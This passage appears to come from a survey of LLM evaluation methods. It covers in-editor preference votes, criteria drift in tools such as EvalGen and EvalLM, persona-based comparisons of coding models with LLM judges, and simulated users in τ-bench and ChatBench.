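Collecting votes where people work is another way to learn more from them. Copilot Arena, which Chi and colleagues presented in 2025, is a code editor add-on that shows programmers two suggested completions from different models as they type. The programmer accepts one, and that choice is the vote. Because the prompt is the programmer's own unfinished code, the vote depends on whether a suggestion fits the surrounding project. Visitors to a chat website may never find out whether an answer works in their project.

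Chi and colleagues collected more than 11,000 such choices between ten models. Their ranking differed from those of existing evaluations, and they attribute this to the different mix of tasks. Preferences varied considerably with the kind of task but little with the programming language. A company choosing an assistant for its programmers would therefore learn more from votes on tasks similar to its own than from votes on code in the same language.

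Programmers still decide quickly whether to accept a suggestion, before they have tested the code or had to change it. In *The RealHumanEval*, these choices poorly predicted how much time a model saved.

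## Studies of evaluators who revise their criteria as they read

Arena's voters never have to explain their choices, but an evaluator who wants to judge the next model by the same standard has to write down what makes an answer good. People often can't do this fully until they have read some answers. For example, someone who wants contract summaries may not think to require the cancellation date until a summary leaves it out.

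For *EvalLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight people who design prompts for new applications. Several had started with criteria based on their goals or on earlier research, then added more when they found unexpected flaws in the outputs. They also had to work out what counted as success on their existing criteria. Checking outputs by hand took so much effort that they read only one to three after each change to a prompt.

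### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for changes evaluators make to their criteria because of the outputs they read while grading. They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a model's outputs.

In EvalGen, GPT-4 first reads the developer's prompt and proposes criteria, such as a length limit or a certain tone. The developer edits the list. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, which may be short Python programs or instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer gives a sample of outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades.

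To measure the match, EvalGen uses the coverage C, the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate F, the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject. It combines them as

alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

which is low if either part is poor. In a trial on 100 product descriptions, the researchers graded everything themselves but gave EvalGen only 16 of the grades. Its four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions and rejected 39% of the good ones, for an alignment of 66%. An earlier tool that took no human advice on criteria needed nine checks to catch 49%, with the same rate of false failures. On notes from medical calls, however, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs.

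Nine professionals who build products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. In their task, GPT-3.5 had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Most began with suggested criteria, and two graded some outputs first. One who hadn't graded first said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

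Five of the nine participants wanted new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, had rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those made up mostly of proper nouns. Another hadn't considered whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike".

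Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. EvalGen handled this awkwardly because participants had to finish a round before they could add a criterion. One participant twice gave a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, so the tool received grades based on a standard the participant no longer held.

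More grading didn't always help. One participant wanted the model to ignore anything that appeared only as a hashtag, while another just wanted it to leave out the # symbol. EvalGen gave both of them a check that searched for the symbol, which suited only the second person. When participants rated how well the final checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7, the median was 4 and no rating was above 6.

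Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria settle after a few hours, because the criteria had changed in response to a particular model's output, and another model may make different mistakes. Their study was too short to tell. It also gave most participants somebody else's task, and people who know a task well might have firmer criteria from the start.

### What experts and lay users add

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians and five maths teachers to write criteria for tasks in their own fields. Ten lay users who had received nutrition advice or help with maths also wrote criteria, as did five language models. Each person and model wrote criteria for three prompts before seeing any answers, then revised them after reading three answers to each prompt.

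The experts' first criteria were often technical. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Lay users focused more on clear language, layout and format, such as a short introduction to quadratic equations before the details. The models' criteria mostly repeated the requirements in the prompt.

After reading the answers, the experts paid much more attention to presentation. The dietitians, who had written no criteria about whether an answer was understandable, added an average of 4.2 each, compared with 1.8 for lay users. Szymanski and colleagues also associate lay users with tone, although they counted more criteria about tone from the experts.

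Experts also added rules about content after reading answers. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling to someone trying to lose weight, a dietitian added a rule against both. That rule would make sense for any model's answers. Other additions are harder to judge. One answer began by saying whether a cereal was a good choice, and a dietitian then required every answer to do the same. The dietitian may have recognised good practice or simply copied what the model happened to do.

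Experts, lay users and models produced more similar criteria after reading the same answers. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether some criteria drift is overfitting, meaning that the criteria suit these answers but would work badly on others. They propose that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if there is enough money, return later to look for errors and omissions. Lay users would add theirs during usability testing, and language models would draft basic checks from the prompt. Nobody has tried this workflow in practice, and the study didn't test whether any group's criteria led to more reliable scores.

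### Tools that help people revise

In EvalLM, a tool by Kim and colleagues, the user describes each criterion in ordinary language. GPT-4 compares the outputs of two prompts on each criterion and explains its scores. It also reviews the criteria and suggests clarifying vague ones, merging overlapping ones and splitting those that are too broad. One participant accepted a suggestion to split "engagingness" into simplicity and creativity.

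Twelve people with experience writing prompts used EvalLM for 35 minutes on one task and graded outputs by hand for 35 minutes on another. The tasks were to write prompts for explaining science to young children and for finding new angles on a news story.

| Average per participant | With GPT-4's help | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs evaluated | 20.4 | 10.1 |
| Changes to criteria | 22.7 | 13.3 |
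| Prompts tried | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| Criteria at the end | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Own rating of the criteria's clarity, out of 7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

Participants were about equally satisfied with their final prompts with or without help, but with help they tried 41% fewer prompts. (The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 59%, but that is the number of prompts tried with help as a share of the number tried without it.) GPT-4 assessed the outputs first and most participants checked only some of its verdicts, so they didn't read all of the extra outputs closely.

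No outsider graded the final prompts or criteria, so the study doesn't show that either was better. GPT-4's suggestions had changed 79% of the final criteria, so it is unclear how far they were the participants' own. One participant preferred working by hand because the tool's feedback crowded out her own ideas. Participants also revised their prompts and criteria together, so a change to either could raise the score.

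Kim and colleagues tested how often GPT-4 agreed with human votes on 19 writing and role-play requests from MT-bench when it used different kinds of criteria. It agreed 63.9% of the time with general criteria and 71.3% with more specific ones. But it agreed 69.9% of the time when it simply chose the better answer without any criteria, so the specific criteria improved agreement only slightly.

In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied 15 practitioners at IBM. The practitioners wrote criteria for judging summaries, answers to questions about company policy, and the inclusiveness of an email about an office party. For each task, they used a rubric on one example and pairwise comparison on another. They could compare an LLM judge's verdicts with their own, make changes and run the judge again until they were satisfied.

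The 15 participants ran 131 evaluations across 90 tasks. If every task had at least one evaluation, at least 49 had only one, so participants often did not revise their criteria. They may have needed fewer revisions because they could see the outputs from the beginning. The most common change was to make the criteria more specific (37%), followed by switching to a different judge model (18%).

Some participants changed their own expected verdicts after reading the judge's explanations. Such a change can be a correction, and one participant thought the judge had been more accurate than they were. But agreement between a person and a judge can therefore rise even if neither the criteria nor the judge has improved.

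Participants interpreted even a familiar word like "inclusive" very differently. Some thought an inclusive email should mention many holidays, others thought it should mention none, and one was concerned with whether the gift exchange stayed under $40. Two teams could therefore both report a score for inclusiveness but have measured quite different things.

### Old grades under new criteria

When an evaluator changes the criteria, earlier grades no longer mean the same thing as later ones. In an invented example, an evaluator grades 20 answers from model A for correctness, and 15 pass. Some of the correct answers contain technical terms that the intended readers won't know, so the evaluator adds the criterion "no unexplained jargon". Only 9 of the same 20 answers now pass, and the pass rate falls from 75% to 45%.

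| Criteria | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Correct, with no unexplained jargon | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

If the evaluator keeps A's old grades and uses both criteria for B, A appears to win 15 to 12. If the evaluator regrades A on both criteria, B wins 12 to 9. A lead of three answers out of 20 could easily be luck, but comparing 15 with 12 would be a mistake with any number of answers, because the two scores are based on different criteria.

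How much the evaluator has to regrade depends on the change. After adding a requirement, the evaluator needs to reread only the 15 answers that passed, since the others would still fail. After relaxing a rule, as EvalGen's users did with proper nouns, only the answers that failed need rereading. If the evaluator redefines a criterion completely, any of the grades could change.

An LLM judge can regrade hundreds of answers quickly, but it may not follow the new criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of the criteria and leaving the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% for those written by a LLaMA model. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Most real revisions are also less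 drastic than a reversal. Still, it would be sensible to reread some of the old answers and check that the judge has changed its verdict where it should.

Later tools make such checks easier. *Evalet* (2025) breaks outputs into fragments and groups similar ones, which helps users see whether the judge treats them consistently.

Rewording a criterion may not be enough if it covers too much. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports on LLM judges for an educational product. Five of the judges had to check every instruction that applied to a conversation. The developers softened the wording, tried panels of judges and chose a judge model for each task, but could not get these five judges' flag rates into an acceptable range. They thought splitting the instructions among separate judges would probably work better, but decided it wasn't worth the investment.

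### Criteria that fit the answers too well

Criteria that an evaluator writes after reading outputs may describe those outputs rather than good answers in general. Ashktorab and colleagues saw this when participants judged summaries of an article about the auction of a dress from *Gone with the Wind*. One criterion, reasonable for this article but useless for any other, required the summary to describe the dress worn by Vivien Leigh and give the price and date.

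Revising criteria can improve them but also add unnecessary ones. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a system that learns criteria from experts' comments and then refines them. In five of six fields, refinement made the criteria cover more of a reference list, but on average it also added slightly more excessive or inappropriate content. Overall agreement improved in four fields.

Late criteria can also favour one model. An evaluator who reads only model A's answers will write rules against A's faults, while B may have faults that nobody has looked for. An evaluator who already prefers A can find support for that preference by chance. Suppose the two models are equally good and each meets any of ten unrelated criteria half the time. With 20 answers from each model, A has a 7.7% chance of leading by at least five answers on any one criterion. The chance that it does so on at least one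 of the ten is

1 − (1 − 0.077)¹⁰ ≈ 0.55

So more often than not, the evaluator would find a criterion that seems to favour A strongly, even though A's expected lead on it would be zero on new answers.

A possible remedy is for the evaluator to revise the criteria on one sample, preferably with answers from both models and the models' names hidden. The evaluator then freezes the criteria, including any weights and the instructions for an LLM judge, and uses them to score fresh outputs from both models. This final sample should have new prompts as well as new answers, because otherwise a criterion tied to one prompt, such as the one about Vivien Leigh's dress, would still apply. If the final sample reveals another serious fault, the evaluator can report it, but adding it to the criteria means starting again with more fresh outputs.

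Stax, an experimental tool that Google Labs presented in 2025, could support this procedure. Wiltberger describes how developers upload their own test cases and apply LLM judges to the whole set. They can use ready-made judges for qualities such as conciseness or write their own, for example to check that a chatbot is "helpful but not overly chatty". A team with 200 customer questions could use 50 to decide what "overly chatty" means and check the judge's verdicts against its own, then save the wording and score both models on the other 150. Wiltberger doesn't mention a feature that locks criteria or sets test cases aside, so the team might have to do both itself.

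None of the four studies with human evaluators tested the whole procedure. EvalAssist lets people refine criteria on a small sample and then apply them to a full dataset, but participants only refined the criteria. Shankar and colleagues compared checks chosen using 16 grades with a full set of grades, but they had fixed the criteria in advance. A proper test would apply people's first and revised criteria to new outputs and compare how closely each matched the judgments of intended users.

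*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, although language models do the revising. For each task, a model drafts five lists of criteria. The system picks one, adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones, using sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model. The study then used the finished lists to rank separate answers from many models. Across its benchmarks, these rankings agreed with human experts' criteria 9% better than the best rival method's did, and a second round of revision consistently improved the agreement. Revised criteria can therefore work on answers that played no part in the revision, at least when the task stays the same.

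However, Rubricon assumes that the stronger model's answers are better. For each criterion c, it calculates

e(c) = stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate

and removes the criterion if e(c) is below −0.10. Suppose the stronger model avoids unexplained jargon in 60% of its answers and the weaker one in 80%. The result is −0.20, so Rubricon would delete the jargon criterion. That helps if such criteria are usually mistakes, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a higher-scoring model is harder to understand would lose the criterion that could show it.

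## An experiment that adapts both the prompts and the criteria

An evaluator can stop criteria from drifting by writing them down for a particular kind of user before any model answers. In an automated form of vibe-testing, Itzhak and colleagues did this for four imagined programmers and also rewrote the test problems the way each programmer might have asked them. Changing the prompts and criteria together reversed which model came out ahead in several comparisons, but language models stood in for the programmers throughout.

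### From a description to a winner

The process starts with a short self-description. The beginner, for example, is an undergraduate with limited Python experience who needs code that is "very clear and well-explained". A language model can turn such a description into a structured profile. The profile describes how the person would make requests, using the input dimensions from the study of public reviews, and weights each output dimension from 1 to 5.

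For each entry in the profile, a language model suggests two or three changes to a prompt, such as asking for a concise answer. The program combines some of these changes, and the model uses them to rewrite a benchmark problem in the user's voice. A language model then checks whether the new version still has the same goal and correct solution.

The two models being compared answer the rewritten prompt, and the program runs the benchmark's original tests on each answer to get Pass@1. An LLM judge then compares the answers from the user's point of view. For each output dimension, it picks a winner or declares a tie, and gives a confidence level. It judges every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and uses the confidence levels to resolve any conflict between the two verdicts.

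Correctness decides first. If only one answer passes the tests, that model wins, however hard its code is to read. The other criteria count only when both answers pass or both fail. Each model then gets the weights of the dimensions it won, and the higher total wins. In this invented example, both answers pass, and the judge reaches the same four verdicts for two users with different priorities:

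| Criterion | Winner | First user's weight | Second user's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A | 5 | 2 |
| Tone | A | 3 | 1 |
| Cognitive load | B | 4 | 3 |
| Workflow fit | B | 2 | 5 |
| Total | | A wins 8 to 6 | B wins 8 to 3 |

The method ignores the size of each win, so a slightly better tone counts for as much as a far better one.

### Four programmers and four pairs of models

The four personas were a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer, who wants efficient solutions with little commentary. The researchers wrote the persona descriptions and chose the weights before running the experiments. The judges used seven criteria. Five came from the earlier list: clarity, tone, workflow fit, cognitive load and anthropomorphism. The other two were whether an answer respects the task's setting and limits and whether it suits the intended user.

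The experiment compared GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o and with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It also compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with the 14-billion-parameter version. Most people would expect the first model in each pair to be better.

Itzhak and colleagues used 100 problems from MBPP+ and 100 from HumanEval+, but to save money they used HumanEval+ only for the two GPT-5.1 pairs. As a control, they also tested neutral paraphrases, which might only add "Perform the following task:" to the prompt. If these had shifted the results as much as the personalised prompts did, rewording alone could have explained the shift.

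*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used a similar control a year earlier. It compared benchmark questions rewritten in the styles of different personas with the same questions in standard American English. But it adapted only the prompts and still graded responses against the benchmark's original answers.

The table shows how often the first model in each pair won on MBPP+, for the personas at either end of the range.

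| Models | Persona | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 vs GPT-4o | Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| | Advanced | 88% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 vs GPT-OSS-20B | Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| | Advanced | 91% | 93% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro vs Gemma 3 4B | Beginner | 48% | 44% | 93% |
| | Advanced | 66% | 69% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B vs Qwen3-14B | Beginner | 54% | 54% | 54% |
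| | Advanced | 38% | 40% | 54% |

For the beginner, GPT-5.1 went from clearly losing to GPT-4o with the original prompts to clearly beating it with personalised ones, while neutral paraphrases made almost no difference. For the advanced developer, GPT-5.1's win rate fell by six points with personalised prompts but rose by seven with neutral paraphrases, so the fall may mean very little. Results for the same two models on HumanEval+ were similar, with GPT-5.1's win rate rising from 13% to 90% for the beginner and falling from 92% to 85% for the advanced developer.

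In the column for original prompts, only the criteria change. The judges compared the same pairs of answers for both users, yet GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o 9% of the time for the beginner and 88% of the time for the advanced developer. This is the most direct evidence in the experiment that the same answers can suit two users very differently.

Personalised prompts had the opposite effect on this pair and made the users' preferences more alike. On the original prompts, the four personas were split, with win rates for GPT-5.1 of 9%, 16%, 63% and 88%. On the personalised ones, all four preferred GPT-5.1, with win rates of at least 77%. If users say exactly what they want, they may not need different models.

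Reading some of the answers suggested a reason. GPT-5.1 often gave a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like answers. A beginner would get an explanation from GPT-OSS-20B without asking, but would often have to ask GPT-5.1 for one. The original prompt therefore mostly tests what a model does by default, while the personalised one tests how well it follows detailed instructions. Neither is the right test for every beginner, because some would type a single line and others a careful paragraph.

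The effect was weak for the Qwen models. The beginner's win rate did not change, and the advanced developer's changed the most, from 38% to 54%. The LLM judges also agreed with each other less often on this pair (64% of the time) than on the other three (82% to 85%). Two sizes of the same model probably write similarly, so changing the prompt reveals less difference between them.

### What was reversed

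GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o both solved about 93% of the original MBPP+ problems, so the test hardly separated them, and the experiment did not overturn a clear benchmark result. The reversal was between two sets of judgments about style and usefulness, one for the original prompts and one for the personalised prompts.

In one check, Itzhak and colleagues counted every problem that both models solved as a tie. GPT-5.1's win rate over GPT-4o for the beginner then rose only from 2% to 15%, compared with 9% to 94% in the main results. They conclude that problems both models solved mostly do not drive the shifts. For this pair, however, those problems seem to account for most of the increase, since 72 of the 85 percentage points disappear when they are counted as ties. This is not a flaw in the method, because clarity matters most when both answers work.

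The weights made little difference. With equal weights for all seven criteria, GPT-5.1's win rate over GPT-4o still rose from 9% to 92% for the beginner and fell from 87% to 74% for the advanced developer. One reason is that the four personas' weights differed only for clarity, workflow fit and anthropomorphism. The judge's idea of what a beginner would like therefore affected the result much more than the weights did.

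Itzhak and colleagues also ran a check that ignored correctness, and they report similar results. The published win rates and tie rates for the Gemini and Qwen pairs are identical to the main results in all 24 cases, to two decimal places. At least one of the two Google models failed about 17% of the original problems, so removing the correctness rule should have changed some of the rates. The table may repeat the main results by mistake, in which case it doesn't show the rule's effect.

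### Rewriting changes several things together

The original MBPP+ exercise about numbers that differ in one binary digit is 18 words long. GPT-5.1's version for the beginner is about 180 words long and requires an explanation before each block of code, a recap, a link to survey data, small experiments to try, and a reflection on their results. The added length, setting, constraints and style requirements could each have favoured GPT-5.1.

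To test the effect of length, Itzhak and colleagues made versions that added only one to three words, such as "simple" for the beginner or "efficient" for the advanced developer. Most were shorter than the neutral paraphrases. These are GPT-5.1's win rates against GPT-OSS-20B:

| Prompt | Beginner | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 91% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 6% | 93% |
| One to three personal words | 16% | 84% |
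| Full personalisation | 77% | 58% |

A few well-chosen words moved both results in the same direction as the full rewrite, so length can't be the whole explanation, but the shift was only about a fifth as large. According to the judges, a beginner who just asks for a "simple" function would still be much better off with GPT-OSS-20B.

The control does not show what caused the rest. To find out, researchers could add the setting, the constraints and the request for an explanation one at a time. They could also give the judge answers to another user's prompt. If GPT-5.1 still won for the beginner when the prompt came from the advanced developer, its advantage would have more to do with long instructions in general than with the beginner's needs.

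Rewriting a prompt can also change the task. To check for this, the researchers ran the original tests on answers from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that 87% of problems were solved with both the original and the personalised prompt. They treat this as a lower limit on the share of prompts that preserved the task, because an answer can fail for other reasons, such as a changed format. They read 20 of the prompts that failed the check and judged that all 20 preserved the task.

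In at least one published example, though, the test may not match the personalised prompt. The AI researcher's version of the binary-digit problem asks for a function that returns a dictionary of extra information as well as true or false. An answer that did so would fail a test expecting only true or false, while one that ignored the request would pass. Because correctness is considered first, the model that did what the user asked could lose. About 32% of this persona's personalised prompts led to a failure by GPT-5.1, GPT-4o or both, compared with 7% of the original prompts.

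A rewrite may also fail to sound like the user. *PersonaFactory* (2026) restyled the user's messages in a large collection of conversations and had a language model grade more than 550,000 of them. The model graded 96.6% as keeping the original intent but only 67.1% as matching the persona's style. The 96.6% isn't comparable with the 87%, because a model that reads a prompt can miss problems that show up when code runs. Itzhak and colleagues did not measure style in this way, and some of their rewrites seem out of character. When Qwen3-32B rewrote the binary-digit problem for the advanced developer, who likes concise answers, the resulting prompt included requirements for benchmarks against a simpler version and a discussion of parallel processing.

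### Contestant, writer and judge

GPT-5.1 wrote the personalised prompts for the main results and competed in two of the four pairs. It also judged both of those pairs, alongside GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, which were also contestants in the experiment. Its prompts might suit the kind of answer it writes well, and its verdicts might be biased towards its own answers, as Epoch AI found that models' verdicts are.

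Removing the votes of any judge that was also competing hardly changed the GPT-4o comparison. Personalised prompts still raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner from 14% to 93%. Against GPT-OSS-20B, this check left Qwen3-14B as the only judge. GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner still rose, from 7% to 72%, but for the advanced developer it fell from 88% to 40%, putting the smaller model ahead. In the main results, GPT-5.1 had kept a narrow lead for the advanced developer. For the AI researcher, GPT-5.1 won only 20% of the time with personalised prompts.

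The results depended more on who wrote the prompts. With Qwen3-32B's versions, GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B rose from 4% to 40% for the beginner, but GPT-OSS-20B remained ahead. Itzhak and colleagues suspect that the judges caused the change, since GPT-5.1 did not judge this run. However, GPT-OSS-20B was both a judge and a competitor. Because the prompt writer and the judges both changed, the check can't show which was responsible.

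The comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B separates the roles most clearly. GPT-5.1 wrote the prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B judged the answers, so neither compared model took part in its own assessment. Gemini's win rate for the beginner still rose from 48% to 93%. Self-preference therefore can't explain the whole effect, although models from different companies may favor similar kinds of answers.

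The order of the answers had little effect. When the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as ties instead of using the judge's confidence to settle them, most win rates moved by only a few points. The Qwen pair had more ties, which fits the judges' difficulty in telling those models apart.

### Judging on someone else's behalf

Six graduate students compared answers the same way the LLM judges did, without knowing which model had written them. Each spent about an hour on 12 comparisons and tried to decide what a beginner or an advanced developer would prefer. The study covered 32 different comparisons, most of them on original prompts.

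| Who agreed on the overall winner | Original prompts | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 94% | 40% |
| A person and an LLM judge | 89% | 50% |
| Two LLM judges | 91% | 100% |

The agreement on original prompts supports the finding that the original answers suit the two kinds of user differently, which is half of the main result. This support is weaker than it looks because the researchers had left out very long answers and cases where the LLM judges disagreed too much. On individual criteria, people and judges agreed well about tone but hardly better than chance about anthropomorphism, which has the highest possible weight in the beginner's profile.

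Itzhak and colleagues call the study's results for personalised prompts inconclusive. The students found the work exhausting, sometimes skimmed long answers and couldn't always tell whether an answer met a technical request. Itzhak and colleagues also accept that the shift may partly reflect the judges' own preferences. The experiment's 94% win rate therefore has no support from human evaluation yet.

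Other studies give mixed evidence on how well people and models judge on behalf of a user they know only from a description. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science students made 419 choices between answers for users with written profiles. An LLM judge agreed with the majority about 90% of the time. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked paid participants which of two conversations a described user would find more satisfying. The participants agreed with each other 47% of the time and with LLM judges 59% of the time. Much of the disagreement involved ties, which participants chose in 22% of their ratings and the two judge models chose in 0.6% and 7.4%.

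LLM judges may also overrate personalisation. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected 1,101 human judgments of answers that a model had adapted to facts about a real user. In 54.6% of cases, people considered the adapted answer no better than a generic one, while LLM judges gave such answers inflated scores. The models in that study were given the relevant facts but not told how to use them, whereas the personalised coding prompts state the user's wishes explicitly. Even so, a judge that rewards any visible sign of personalisation could have enlarged the shift in both studies.

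High agreement between outside people and LLM judges would still not prove that either knows what the user wants. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) checked the judgments of both against real users' own answers. On 300 opinion-survey questions, GPT-4 picked the answer that the described person had given 62% of the time, and a majority of three outside people did so 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%. The descriptions often lacked information relevant to the question, just as knowing that someone is a doctor is little help in guessing which drinks they like.

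### From archetypes to real users

The four personas are archetypes, and actual programmers may not fit them. Itzhak and colleagues tried two profiles based on what real people had posted publicly: a beginner who posts in a Reddit forum for learning Python, and the programming YouTube channel Fireship. They compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B on 25 problems. For the Reddit beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 4% to 68%, much as it did for the invented beginner.

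GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 28% to 53% for the YouTube profile but fell from 91% to 58% for the invented advanced developer. The paper incorrectly describes these shifts as being in the same direction. The results probably differed because the YouTube profile combines expert knowledge with a preference for simple, tutorial-style explanations that suit the channel's audience. An evaluator who classed the channel's creator as an "advanced developer" would have predicted the wrong winner for the original prompts.

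Neither of these people checked their profile, wrote the prompts or chose between the answers. The problems were also short exercises from a benchmark, not bugs in the Reddit user's homework or code for the next video. Each model answered in one turn, so a user who received too little explanation could not ask for more. That could matter a great deal for GPT-5.1, whose short answers to the original prompts might have needed only one follow-up question.

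The experiment also doesn't show whether the method can predict which model a person would later choose. Gârbacea and colleagues came closer by predicting Arena voters' personal rankings, but those rankings came from votes people had already cast.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tested a more direct approach. They collected 4,200 choices from 32 trained annotators, who picked one of two chatbot answers or said they had no preference. For each new pair, they gave a language model up to eight of the same person's earlier choices, in some versions with that person's spoken reasons, and had it predict the person's choice.

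Examples with reasons worked best, raising average accuracy from 50% to 54% in judgments of which answer was more helpful and from 45% to 51% in judgments of harmlessness. The best single setup gained 9.9 points. Examples from a different person helped far less, so the model learned something about individuals. But He and colleagues report that the method did no better than always guessing the answer each person gives most often.

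A test of the automated pipeline needs a similar baseline. In such a test, 100 programmers could describe themselves, use two unnamed models on their own work for a month, and then choose one. If 70 chose model A, predicting A for everyone would be right 70% of the time, so the pipeline would be useful only if it predicted more than 70% of the choices correctly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o would be a poor pair for this test, because GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o for all four personas in the personalised results. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B would be a better pair, because GPT-5.1 won 77% of the personalised comparisons for the beginner but only 43% for the AI researcher.

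## Simulated users as a substitute for people

Having 100 programmers use two models for a month would be slow and expensive, and researchers would have to repeat the study for every new model. Many evaluators therefore use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user's part in the conversation. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports that each conversation with a real person cost $5.33 to $6.50 and lasted more than 20 minutes on average, while a conversation with its best simulators cost 9 or 10 cents. An evaluator can also run the same simulated user again next year, when the people from the original study may be hard to find.

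The saving from simulating users is worthwhile only if the simulated conversations predict what would happen with real people. Several studies since 2025 have tested this, with mixed results.

### How a simulated customer works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-known tests of this type. An AI agent handles customer service for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), and a language model plays the customer.

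In one task, the simulator's instructions describe Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instructions add that she is in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent is not given these instructions. It has the shop's rules and tools for looking up and changing orders.

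At each turn, the simulator receives its instructions and the conversation so far, then writes the customer's next message. The agent replies or uses a tool, whose results the customer can't see. When the simulator sends a stop signal, the program compares the shop's database with the only correct outcome. In Mei Davis's case, the agent must return the water bottle, change nothing else and mention both $54.04 and $41.64.

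The customer's wording varies from run to run but the correct outcome doesn't, so evaluators can measure how reliable an agent is. If it succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimated chance that k runs would all succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Yao and colleagues use pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. This consistency matters to a shop that gets the same request from thousands of customers. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, its pass^2 for that task is 15/28, or about 54%. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

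The database check misses much of what a customer might care about. An agent that returned the bottle without asking for confirmation would pass, although the shop's rules require it to ask. The simulator also causes some failures. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed conversations and traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. In another conversation, the simulated customer accepted the agent's recommendation of a lamp without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues reasonably point out that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, but the results will be realistic only if simulated customers make such mistakes about as often as people do.

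### Too good at being a user

Chang and colleagues could check this directly, because *ChatBench* had already recorded how people answered exam questions with a chatbot's help. They used GPT-4o as the simulator, with two prompts. In the first, they gave it the question and its options and asked for the first message a user would send. In the second, they added the conversation so far and asked for either a final answer or the user's next message.

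They then trained the simulator on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. Each message from the person became one training example, and so did the person's final answer. For the other 159 questions, the researchers ran ten simulated conversations per question with each chatbot and compared the accuracy with that of real people.

| Prediction of people's accuracy | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: average error | Llama-3.1-8B: correlation | Llama-3.1-8B: average error |
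|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Before training, the simulator was mostly a worse guide to people's results than asking the chatbot each question once, with no user. It couldn't reproduce human mistakes, and there were far more questions that it always got right than questions that people always got right. This is probably because GPT-4o can answer many of the questions itself, so it is less likely to adopt a wrong answer from the chatbot.

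Training helped considerably, but for Llama the correlation was only slightly higher than with the free-text test (0.65 compared with 0.61). The test questions also came from the same study as the training questions and covered the same subjects, with the same two chatbots and participants from the same website. So the result doesn't show that the simulator could predict how people would do with a newer chatbot or with questions of their own.

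### Polite customers make the test easier

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in τ-bench. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, always with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

To summarise how closely each simulator resembled people, they created the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four scores describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives and when, how the user handles clarification, and how the user reacts to errors. Each of these averages several features, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

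2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

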